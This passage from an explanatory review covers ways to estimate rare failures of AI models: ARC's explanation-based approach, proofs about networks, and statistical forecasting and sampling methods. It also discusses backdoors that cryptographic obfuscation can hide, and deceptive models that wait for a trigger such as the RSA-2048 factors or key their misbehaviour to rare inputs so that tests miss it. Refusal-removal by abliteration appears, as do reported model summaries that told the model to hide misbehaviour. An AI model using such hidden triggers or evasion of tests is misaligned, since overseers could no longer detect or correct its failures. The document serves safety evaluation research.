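The last two rows are the clearest evidence that understanding helps. Both proofs take about the same computation, but the one that uses more of the explanation guarantees twice the accuracy. Gross and colleagues also compared networks. Some of their proofs replace a table of attention scores with a much simpler one, and these proofs tended to give better guarantees for networks where the simpler table was closer to the original.

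But even the 95.3% guarantee allows a failure rate of 4.7%, nearly 60 times the true rate of 0.08%, which is too loose to help with rare failures. Shorter proofs give even looser bounds.

Gross and colleagues blame weak guarantees on what they call compounding structureless noise. An explanation describes each part of the network with a small error, and a proof has to allow for the worst way those errors could combine. A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.1 if they are independent. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

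One suggestion is to replace worst-case proofs with the heuristic arguments of Christiano and colleagues, which would presume that errors are independent. This supports ARC's choice of heuristic arguments over proofs, but it gives up the guarantee that a proof would provide. Training may also have made some of the errors correlated.

Later work has extended the idea to other networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as rotations, and obtains tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations allowed. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives an explanation and a formal proof for a ReLU layer that earlier accounts of how networks do modular addition (clock arithmetic) had not explained.

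In all these cases, people had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a computer could in principle construct the proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers with one shared set of features. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative for individual layers, but for the whole model the errors were so large that the proof guaranteed nothing.

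*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines whether such tools describe the model correctly. Researchers often interpret a simpler stand-in for part of a model instead of the model itself. For GPT-2, an early language model, replacing one word of a sentence with a synonym could change most of the stand-in's 20 most active features. In the worst layer, the overlap between the old and new sets fell to 0.27, where 1 would mean no change. Part of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of such substitutions.

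Ladner and Althoff then retrained one stand-in so that it stayed close to GPT-2 even on altered sentences. The largest discrepancy they could not rule out shrank by about 90%, but they could still prove survival for only two or three of the top 20 features. They worked layer by layer because their verification methods can't yet handle a full model. Both 2026 papers concern human-readable features, which ARC doesn't require. But as in the work of Gross and colleagues, useful statements about one layer don't yet combine into a useful statement about the whole network.

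### When finished weights hide the structure

All this work assumes that a clever enough analyst could find the structure in the weights. Winer points out that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to scramble a program so that it still works but an analyst can learn nothing useful from its code beyond its outputs. More exactly, if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no efficient test can distinguish their scrambled versions.

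A standard argument shows how this could hide a backdoor. Suppose that a function turns any 128-bit password into a 256-bit code, and that no efficient test can distinguish these codes from random strings. Now compare three models:

- The clean model never misbehaves.
- The decoy misbehaves if it receives a password that produces the code *y*, where *y* is a random string. There are vastly more codes than passwords, so almost certainly no password produces *y*, and the decoy never misbehaves either.
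- The backdoored model is the same as the decoy, except that its maker calculated *y* from a real password.

Once scrambled, the clean model and the decoy are indistinguishable because they always behave the same way. The decoy and the backdoored model are indistinguishable because they differ only in *y*, and a real code looks random. So no efficient test can tell the clean model from the backdoored one, even with complete access to the scrambled models. For some simple kinds of neural network, cryptographers have also designed backdoors that no efficient analysis of the weights can detect, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

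ARC's formal study of backdoors, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, was motivated partly by an analogy with deceptive models, which Hilton and Mark Xu discuss in a 2024 essay, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Both kinds of model behave well until they meet a particular signal, but a person designs the backdoor, while a deceptive model would acquire its plan in training. The cryptographic argument shows that a skilled attacker could hide a trigger from any practical analysis of the weights, but not that ordinary training would hide one so well.

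### Building the explanation during training

Winer accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless against such obfuscation in the worst case. ARC proposes instead to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. Anyone who obfuscates a model has to start with the original version, so someone who had monitored it from the beginning could see that *y* came from a real password.

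It is unclear what such a record would look like. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network trained without any human games. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determines its weights. In one sense this program explains everything about the network, but you would have to rerun the training to learn anything from it. Winer suggests that the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. He concedes that many of ARC's ideas here are half-baked.

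The Alignment Research Center hopes to explain a model using about as much compute as one extra training run. Nobody has a procedure for explaining a realistic network, so the compute needed has not been measured.

Estimating the failure rate could take far more computation for anyone who doesn't trust the person who observed the training. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps one that happens to fail unusually often. The observer would know this, but there may be no short way to prove it, so the estimator would have to accept the claim without checking it. ARC says that an estimator able to verify the explanation would need more time, by a factor equal to the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is a billion times more computation, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. An outside auditor would therefore have to trust the developer's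 record of training or observe the training directly.

ARC hasn't proved that adequate explanations exist for trained networks, or that an algorithm could find them efficiently enough. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers the first claim very likely but gives the second less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

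### Correlations in the world

Even a perfect explanation of a model might not be enough to estimate its failure rate, because the rate also depends on the inputs. Matolcsi made this objection in 2025, using the example of untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts. ARC replied at the time that an estimate only has to reflect correlations the model has learned.

In 2026, Winer proposed learning about the inputs from samples and analysing only the model mechanistically. Suppose each input is a single number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the model fails when the number is greater than 5. If the true mean is 0, the failure probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Running the model on 10,000 inputs would almost certainly produce no failures, but the average of those inputs would typically be within about 0.01 of the true mean. Someone who had worked out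 from the weights that the model fails above 5 could then calculate the failure probability to within about 5%. Estimating it as accurately by counting failures would take more than a billion runs.

The samples show where most inputs lie, but the estimate of how often rare inputs occur depends on the inputs being normally distributed. Suppose one input in 100,000 is greater than 5 for a reason unrelated to that distribution. The true failure probability would then be about 35 times the estimate, and there would be a 90% chance that the 10,000 samples included no such input.

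Winer acknowledges that the method needs some initial assumption about the distribution of inputs. One suggestion for realistic data is to treat the inputs as the output of a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use. ARC has spent very little time on this, though Winer thinks it has become a series of well-defined technical questions.

Christiano also wants to separate learning about the data from analysing the model. He accepts that learning about the data will require machine learning, and that what it learns about the world will have to hold in new situations. This separation only partly answers Matolcsi's objection. ARC would no longer need the suspect model to have learned the correlation between untruth and unkindness, but another model would have to learn it from data that may contain very few examples.

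### Triggers that are hard to include

If developers use the estimate as a training signal, the input distribution must contain the trigger but need not match real use. Matolcsi reports no reply from ARC to the objection that such a distribution may be too hard to write. Winer's proposal offers only limited help, because a distribution learned from past inputs would assign very little probability to a trigger that has never appeared.

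Matolcsi's hardest case comes from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes. A deceptive model could behave perfectly until someone shows it those primes. It could check them with one multiplication and expect people to find them once computers are powerful enough. The primes would be a reliable sign that the model was no longer in training.

A tester who knew about this plan could build a distribution that includes random primes of the right size. But there are about 10³⁰⁵ of them, so the chance of picking one of the two correct ones is around 10⁻³⁰⁵, and even a perfect estimator would give a failure probability of about that size. Matolcsi argues that training to reduce such a small probability would have no noticeable effect on the model, because the signal would be too weak to distinguish from noise.

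ARC accepted the problem and said it would need more sophisticated versions of low-probability estimation, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. Hilton later suggested describing a distribution that nobody can sample from, which would apply here. The tester could ask how often the model fails on inputs that contain the correct primes. The answer would be close to 1, which gives a strong training signal. Christiano similarly describes ARC's aim as training models on what they would do in situations that developers can't create in the lab.

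This would work for RSA-2048 because people have already thought of it, but a model could use any of countless other puzzles. To know what distribution to ask about, the tester would then first have to learn from the explanation that the model was checking the answer to a puzzle, and which puzzle it was.

### Long answers and tool use

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that the estimation may be impossible. One example is giving ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary and estimating the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

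The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work on random networks gives this objection some support. A language model writes one token at a time, using the same weights for each, much as a recurrent network does. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than the ones it has solved, because reusing weights allows complicated structure to arise by chance. It thinks solving them might be major progress towards a general method. Long answers would therefore be a problem for ARC even if training added no difficulty.

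ARC usually replies that it needs to know the probabilities only "as well as the model does", which might be much easier than knowing them precisely.

### Knowing as much as the model

This reply also answers the objection about correlations, so a lot depends on what the reply means. Matolcsi sees two possible meanings and finds neither satisfactory.

On one reading, the model's knowledge is whatever probabilities training has built into its weights because they were useful. ARC's researchers sometimes said they needed to know what the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), knows. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand this and still can't explain what it would mean for SGD to know how often a 100-word answer ends in a threat.

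On the other, clearer reading, a model that is planning to take over has to consider how likely its signal is to appear, and that probability may be in its activations. Extracting it would be very useful, but Matolcsi argues that this is just the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The probability would be in the activations on the one occasion when the model made its plan, so analysing the model's behaviour over a distribution of inputs seems to be the wrong tool.

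The reply is most convincing for deliberate deception. If neither the model nor its developers can predict when an opportunity will come, the model can't rely on one and may have to act on weak evidence that tests could imitate. But the reply doesn't cover the RSA-2048 trigger, since a model can wait for that signal without predicting when it will arrive. It also doesn't cover accidents, since a model can fail on an unusual combination of inputs without predicting how often that combination occurs, and developers would still want to know about such failures.

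### Training against a flawed estimate

Matolcsi also reports no specific reply from ARC to the objection that training could exploit errors in the estimate instead of making the model safe.

Winer's essay suggests that ARC hopes to avoid the problem by breaking the model into pieces that "can't conspire" against the person analysing it. Looking at one neuron at a time wouldn't achieve this, because deception could arise from how neurons interact even though no single neuron can be deceptive. The pieces must be both simple and independent of one another, so that their errors don't add up in a harmful direction.

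But training against the estimate could undermine that independence. If the estimator treats two pieces as unrelated, training can lower the estimate by creating a connection between them that the explanation omits. ARC would need an algorithm that detects new connections as they form and adds them to the explanation, and it doesn't have one yet.

The train-and-explain version of ARC's conjecture doesn't remove this difficulty, because it matches each explaining procedure to a particular training procedure. Training against the estimates changes the training procedure, so it may require a different explaining procedure. ARC would need an explaining procedure that stays accurate even when training depends on it in order to train safely against its own estimates.

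## How far can statistics go without looking inside?

The trained networks ARC has explained have at most a few dozen parameters, but other researchers already use statistics to estimate rare failures in commercial language models. How well these estimates work depends largely on why a failure is rare.

### Rare outputs and rare inputs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a failure can be rare for two reasons. The model might give a harmful answer to an ordinary question once in a million attempts. Or it might give a harmful answer every time, but only to a question that one user in a million asks. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that input *x* leads to a failure, the overall failure probability is the average of *q* over the input distribution:

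*p* = E over *x* from *D* of [ *q*(*x*) ].

A model with *q*(*x*) = 10⁻⁶ for every input has the same *p* as a model with *q*(*x*) = 1 for one input in a million and 0 for the rest. A tester who tries a new random input each time can't tell these models apart. But asking one ordinary question 10 million times would produce about ten failures in the first model and almost certainly none in the second.

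Parulekar and Liu divide earlier research along similar lines. Wu and Hilton remove the randomness from their models' outputs and look for rare inputs. Angell and colleagues fix the input and look for rare outputs. Jones and colleagues measure *q*(*x*) for many inputs and forecast its highest value among many more, so their method partly covers both rare inputs and rare outputs.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

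Jones and colleagues call a query's chance of producing a harmful answer, *q*(*x*), its elicitation probability. A query with a one in a million chance and a query with a one in a trillion chance would both almost certainly pass a test, but their elicitation probabilities show that the first is a million times more likely to fail.

To forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. The average of many independent draws tends towards a normal distribution, and a similar theorem covers the largest draw. If the distribution of the largest draw, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, it belongs to one of three families. One family suits many quantities with a firm upper limit, and another suits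 quantities whose extreme values become rarer only slowly. The third, the Gumbel family, covers most cases in between, including the normal distribution.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *q*), and assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high enough scores

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

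which is a straight line on a graph. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to queries too rare to appear there. The theorem doesn't guarantee that these scores belong to the Gumbel family, or say how far into the tail the line begins. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern partly by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls predictably with more optimisation. Trying more queries is also a kind of optimisation.

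If the line holds, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is about 10⁻⁶, and the tenth highest, which marks the top 1% of queries, is about 10⁻⁸. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter over a tenfold range, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, the forecast is:

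| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | One in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −6 | One in a million |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | One in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | One in 2,400 |

All 1,000 tests would almost certainly pass. But someone who found the riskiest of 100,000 queries could expect a harmful answer after trying it a few thousand times. The forecast is sensitive to the few highest scores. If the highest elicitation probability in the test set were three times as high, the forecast would be one in 400 instead of one in 2,400.

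A developer can use this method without the model's weights. They need either the probabilities the model assigns to particular words or enough samples to measure each elicitation probability directly.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. In most experiments, they forecast how likely the model was to produce one specific sentence containing dangerous information, because a single run of the model gives the probability of a fixed sentence. The test sets contained 100 to 1,000 queries.

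The log-normal baseline used for comparison assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and fits that distribution's mean and standard deviation to the whole test set. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
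| Share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a high threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one target output in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but occasionally very inaccurate. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. Such estimates might help a developer identify the bad forecasts.

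The baseline failed because a normal distribution that fits most of the scores has too thin a tail. The baseline underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. As the test sets grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the baseline's error on the share of risky queries rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, while the Gumbel method's error fell slightly. Wu and Hilton's Gaussian fit to logits had the same weakness.

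The last row of the table matters because many small risks can add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

A model can give the same dangerous information in many different words, so the probability of one sentence is only a proxy for the probability that the model gives the information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the test set gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. These errors are small partly because sampling can measure only fairly large probabilities, which leaves less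 room for a forecast to be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues also asked whether any of 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. The Gumbel method's average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half the baseline's. They caution that these answers may not reflect how the model would behave in an open-ended task.

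Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces a bias of this kind to how the method plots the test scores. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one in 1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line rises too fast. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the test set and the tail is a straight line, the average forecast matches the highest score expected among 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment contains. This overestimate gives a small safety margin, but only if the tail has the assumed shape.

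### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer to a given query, using far fewer samples than direct measurement needs. They use importance sampling, as Wu and Hilton did, but over outputs instead of inputs. They sample from a less safe copy of the model, which they call the proposal model.

To make this copy, they compare the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction linked to refusing, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less often. A judge model decides which of the copy's answers are harmful. Each harmful answer is then weighted as usual, by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

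Suppose the original model begins its answer with "Sure" once in 10,000 attempts and then always gives harmful instructions, but otherwise refuses. The unsafe copy begins with "Sure" half the time. Each harmful answer from the copy has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 0.0001, with a typical error of 4%. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

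Real answers are much longer, and the ratio between the two probabilities changes with every word, so a few samples can dominate the average. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the original model's word probabilities into the copy's. They can also have the copy write only the opening of an answer and the original model write the rest. Both probabilities are the same from that point on, so they cancel in the ratio. They use 10% of the queries to search for the best settings.

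On the StrongREJECT requests, this method matched naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. It also needed fewer samples to estimate how often two models flattered the user or made up facts, with the biggest advantage when these behaviours were rarest. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to confirm probabilities much below 10⁻⁴. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method's far smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, are right.

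The method makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it requires access to the weights. The unsafe copy must also readily produce the harmful answers that the original model would occasionally give. If a failure is unrelated to refusal, weakening refusal may not make it more common, and the samples may miss it.

### New wordings of the same request

An estimate of how likely a model is to answer a request harmfully can be accurate for one wording and far off for another. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most dangerous rewrite raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%, and Phi-4's from about one in a million to 19%.

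The rewrites made 7,725 queries in all. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of them to a test set and used it to forecast the risk in the other 70%. If *F*(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability above 10%, a batch of 100 new queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one such query.

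The forecasts were reliable, but the test was fairly easy. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. If the split was by individual rewrite, the deployment set mostly contained new wordings of requests already in the test set, since the chance that all 25 rewrites of a request went into the deployment set is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. The formula also uses the observed shares without extrapolating, so it assigns zero probability to any risk above the highest one in the test set. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates to improve the method of Jones and colleagues, which does extrapolate.

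### Sampling without an unsafe copy

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a method, Weighted Ensemble, in which the original model writes every word. It spends more of the computation on partial answers that seem likely to become harmful:

1. Start many answers with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Have the model extend each answer by a few words.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups. Early on, the groups contain answers with similar activations, and later they contain answers with similar harmfulness scores.
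4. Give each group about the same number of answers by copying some at random and dropping others. Divide the group's total weight equally among its answers.
5. Repeat the last three steps until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose ten of 1,000 partial answers look suspicious, so they carry 1% of the weight. If the sample is split equally between suspicious answers and the rest, the suspicious group grows to 500 answers with a weight of 0.00002 each, so its total weight is still 1%. Badly chosen groups make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average.

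Liu and colleagues compared methods on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples each. The average Weighted Ensemble estimate was 14% to 26% away from the reference rate, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But the reference rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for naive sampling to detect with the same number of samples.

A test with a small story-writing model looked at a rarer event, the model writing a toxic story, which had a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The best version of Weighted Ensemble was only about twice as efficient as naive sampling. Its average estimate over 40 runs was within 5% of the reference value, but the spread between runs was larger than that value.

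Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story, then reused the old samples to estimate the new probability. Samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because the unsafe copy had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The best versions of Weighted Ensemble gave estimates within about 2%.

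*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from physics to estimate how often a tiny model, given the opening of a children's story, continues it with text that only an advanced reader could understand. The program repeatedly cuts a story off partway through and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects each new ending so that stories with unusual readability scores become more common, then reweights the results to recover the true probabilities.

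This method reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than naive sampling could with about the same number of generated words. Doubling the length of the runs changed the estimates for some of the rarest scores by nearly their full size, so those estimates give little more than the order of magnitude. Many of the rare stories scored highly because the model had got stuck repeating a syllable, which a simple filter could prevent.

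This technique needs a score that changes gradually, so that small edits can lead towards the rare event. Readability changes gradually, but many safety failures either happen or don't. Dorman and colleagues note that for such failures, developers would need to build a smoother score that correlates with the failure.

### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate from it instead of reweighting its answers. They studied Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" version of it, from which someone had removed the refusal direction. Before each word, both models assign logits to every possible next word, and the method blends them:

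blended logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × abliterated logits.

At α = 1 the blend is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the abliterated one. In between, the blend complies with harmful requests more often than the original does, so measuring its compliance rate takes fewer runs. The method has three steps:

1. Starting at α = 0.95, lower α in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each step, until the blend complies at least half the time.
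2. Go back towards α = 1 with up to 100 runs at each step, and stop when none of the runs complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

For example, if the rate is 30% at α = 0.5, 6% at 0.6 and 1.2% at 0.7, it falls by a factor of five with each step of 0.1. Extending the line to α = 1, the original model, gives a rate of about one in 10,000.

Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may break down in other settings. There is some mathematical reason to expect a straight line. The blend's log-probability for each word is a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities, plus a correction that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If the corrections are small, the log-probability of any one answer is close to a straight line in α. But the compliance rate sums the probabilities of many answers,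 whose lines have different slopes. If the original model has a way of failing that the abliterated model rarely shows, that failure could go unnoticed along most of the path and still account for most of the compliance rate at α = 1. The line would then underestimate that rate.

The figure of 30 times fewer runs comes from a ranking test. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that Qwen had never complied with in 100 attempts, and tested how well each method predicted which would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method ranked the requests as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. A good ranking doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate, because multiplying every estimate by 1,000 wouldn't change the ranking. The method also beat importance sampling, but only a basic version that drew every answer from the abliterated model, without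 the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use.

### Testing the methods on a hidden trigger

Although none of these methods explains how the model works, they need different kinds of access and make different assumptions:

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Kind of rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value forecast | Word probabilities or many samples | The highest scores continue along a straight line | Rare outputs, and rare inputs that resemble tested ones |
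| Importance sampling over outputs | Weights | The unsafe copy readily gives the same harmful answers | Rare outputs |
| Weighted Ensemble | Activations and a harmfulness score | Partial answers show early signs of harm | Rare outputs |
| Rewriting story endings | Ability to restart partway through an answer | The score changes gradually | Rare outputs |
| Extrapolation between models | Logits of the model and a less safe version | The log failure rate follows a straight line | Rare outputs |

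Suppose a model always does something catastrophic when the input contains a secret code phrase, but otherwise behaves exactly like a clean model. If the phrase appears in one query in ten million, a test set of 1,000 queries has a 99.99% chance of not containing it. When the test set doesn't contain the phrase, every elicitation probability in it is the same for both models, so an extreme value forecast is the same too.

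Importance sampling over outputs does no better, because weakening refusal doesn't put the code phrase into the query. Even if it happened to set off the hidden behaviour, the reweighting would correctly reduce the estimate to almost zero, because the original model is safe on that query. A developer who read the raw answers might still notice something alarming. Weighted Ensemble and the method of Dorman and colleagues also work on one prompt at a time, so they have the same limitation.

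Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their extrapolation to a whole red-teaming process, which would vary the inputs as well. But blending two models only changes how they answer, so the code phrase would be just as rare at every value of α unless the red team adapts its attacks to the blended model.

These methods do better with another of ARC's examples, the deceptive model that misbehaves at random once in a billion answers. The misbehaviour has a small probability on any ordinary query, so sampling over outputs could reveal it. The tester would still need an unsafe copy that misbehaves in the same way more often, and a judge that recognises the misbehaviour. The model could also defeat the test by basing its "random" choice on a hash of the input, so that only rare inputs trigger the misbehaviour.

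Forecasting could also detect a trigger that takes effect gradually. If the model in Hilton's 2032 example became slightly more likely to misbehave with each clue about the date, some articles in the test set would have higher elicitation probabilities. The forecast would fail if the model did nothing unusual until the clues were conclusive.

### Missing kinds of input

The same problem can arise without any deception. Schwarzer and Niekum consider a risky kind of input that makes up a share ε of all queries. The chance that it is absent from *m* test queries but appears at least once among *n* deployment queries is

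(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

Suppose one kind of query makes up one in 100,000 queries. With 1,000 tests and a million deployment queries, there is a 99% chance that this kind is absent from the tests but appears in deployment. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the other kinds of query, and the forecast may be far too low. With a larger test set, only rarer kinds of query are likely to be missed, but some can still be missed as long as the deployment is much larger than the test.

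Real prompts gave similar results. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to show a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others.

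Jones and colleagues' forecasts, by contrast, were more often too high. This may be because a model wrote all their queries about a given substance from the same instructions. Those queries varied less than real users' queries do, so a small test set was more likely to represent the rest.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the line a small test set would predict. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training data included the rare, strong attacks the small test sets usually missed. They did not test the method on a shift they had not anticipated, so it is unclear whether it protects against a trigger nobody suspects.

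They point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that uses only common inputs can predict the rare scores. A hidden code phrase is the extreme case, because scores on all other inputs carry no information about it.

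## When is statistical evidence enough in practice?

Many release decisions don't depend on the failures that statistical methods are worst at predicting. A developer usually only needs to know whether a model's failure probability is below the highest rate they can accept, and an estimate within a factor of ten is often enough to tell. Most of the forecasts that Jones and colleagues made for a commercial model were that accurate. ARC's methods don't yet work on large trained models, so statistical estimates are the only realistic option for those models.

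Developers can also collect data from a model while it runs. During training, OpenAI's models write summaries to keep track of long tasks, and OpenAI monitors these summaries. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training contained instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could measure this eightfold difference without explaining how either model works. But monitoring can detect problems late. An unreleased model wrote jailbreak-like instructions into its summaries on 18 July, and OpenAI didn't discover them until 9 August. Such a delay is acceptable only if the developer can still undo the damage.

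Even a simple comparison between models can require many samples. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when they sampled a few answers per request, but to more requests when they sampled 1,000.

### Four conditions

Statistical evidence is enough when:

- the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive in use;
- the tail continues smoothly wherever the developer extrapolates beyond the tests;
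- no hidden trigger causes failures that ordinary inputs give no sign of;
- the tolerable failure rate is high enough for testing, or a modest extrapolation from it, to reach.

A developer can check some of these. The last takes only arithmetic. The developer can compare the test prompts with logs of real use to see roughly how representative they are, and can use the test scores to check whether the tail is smooth, though only as far as the tests reach. But no number of good outputs can rule out a hidden trigger. The developer has to judge how much damage one could do and how likely one is, using other evidence such as who could have tampered with the training data.

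### A recoverable error at one in 100,000

Suppose a shop's AI assistant sometimes promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer. Customers use the assistant a million times a day, and the shop can tolerate ten such errors a day, a rate of 10⁻⁵.

By the 3/*N* rule, 300,000 clean tests would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit. But a good model could easily fail such a strict test. The shop could instead run a million tests and accept the model if it makes at most four errors:

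| True failure rate | Chance of no errors in 300,000 tests | Chance of at most four errors in a million tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (the limit) | 5% | 3% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22% | 44% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 74% | 99.6% |

The larger test is slightly less likely to pass a model whose failure rate is at the limit, and much more likely to pass one that fails a tenth as often. Both tests are practical if a program can check the answers.

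Now suppose the first condition is false because real customers ask stranger questions than the testers did, and the true error rate is 10⁻⁴. The assistant will make about 100 errors on its first day. Even if customers report only a third of them, the shop will receive about 33 complaints when it expected ten at most. It can honour the promises, costing it about 100 refunds, correct the assistant and add the new questions to its tests.

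### An irreversible error at one in a billion

Suppose instead that an AI agent makes 1,000 decisions a day at a chemical plant, and one kind of wrong decision would release a poisonous gas. The operator limits the probability of that error to 10⁻⁹ per decision, or about one release in 2,700 years.

The operator can't learn the rate from experience, because the first failure is the disaster. Showing that the rate is below the limit would take 3 billion decisions without a failure, or about 8,200 years of operation. A simulator would be faster. If each simulated decision takes a minute of computing, 10,000 machines could run 3 billion tests in about seven months, which would be expensive but possible.

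However, the simulator would then have to be almost perfect. Suppose one real decision in 100 million involves a combination of faults that the simulator never produces, and the agent always fails when this combination occurs. The agent could pass all 3 billion tests, but its true failure rate would be at least 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. The plant's records wouldn't help, because the combination occurs only about once in 270 years.

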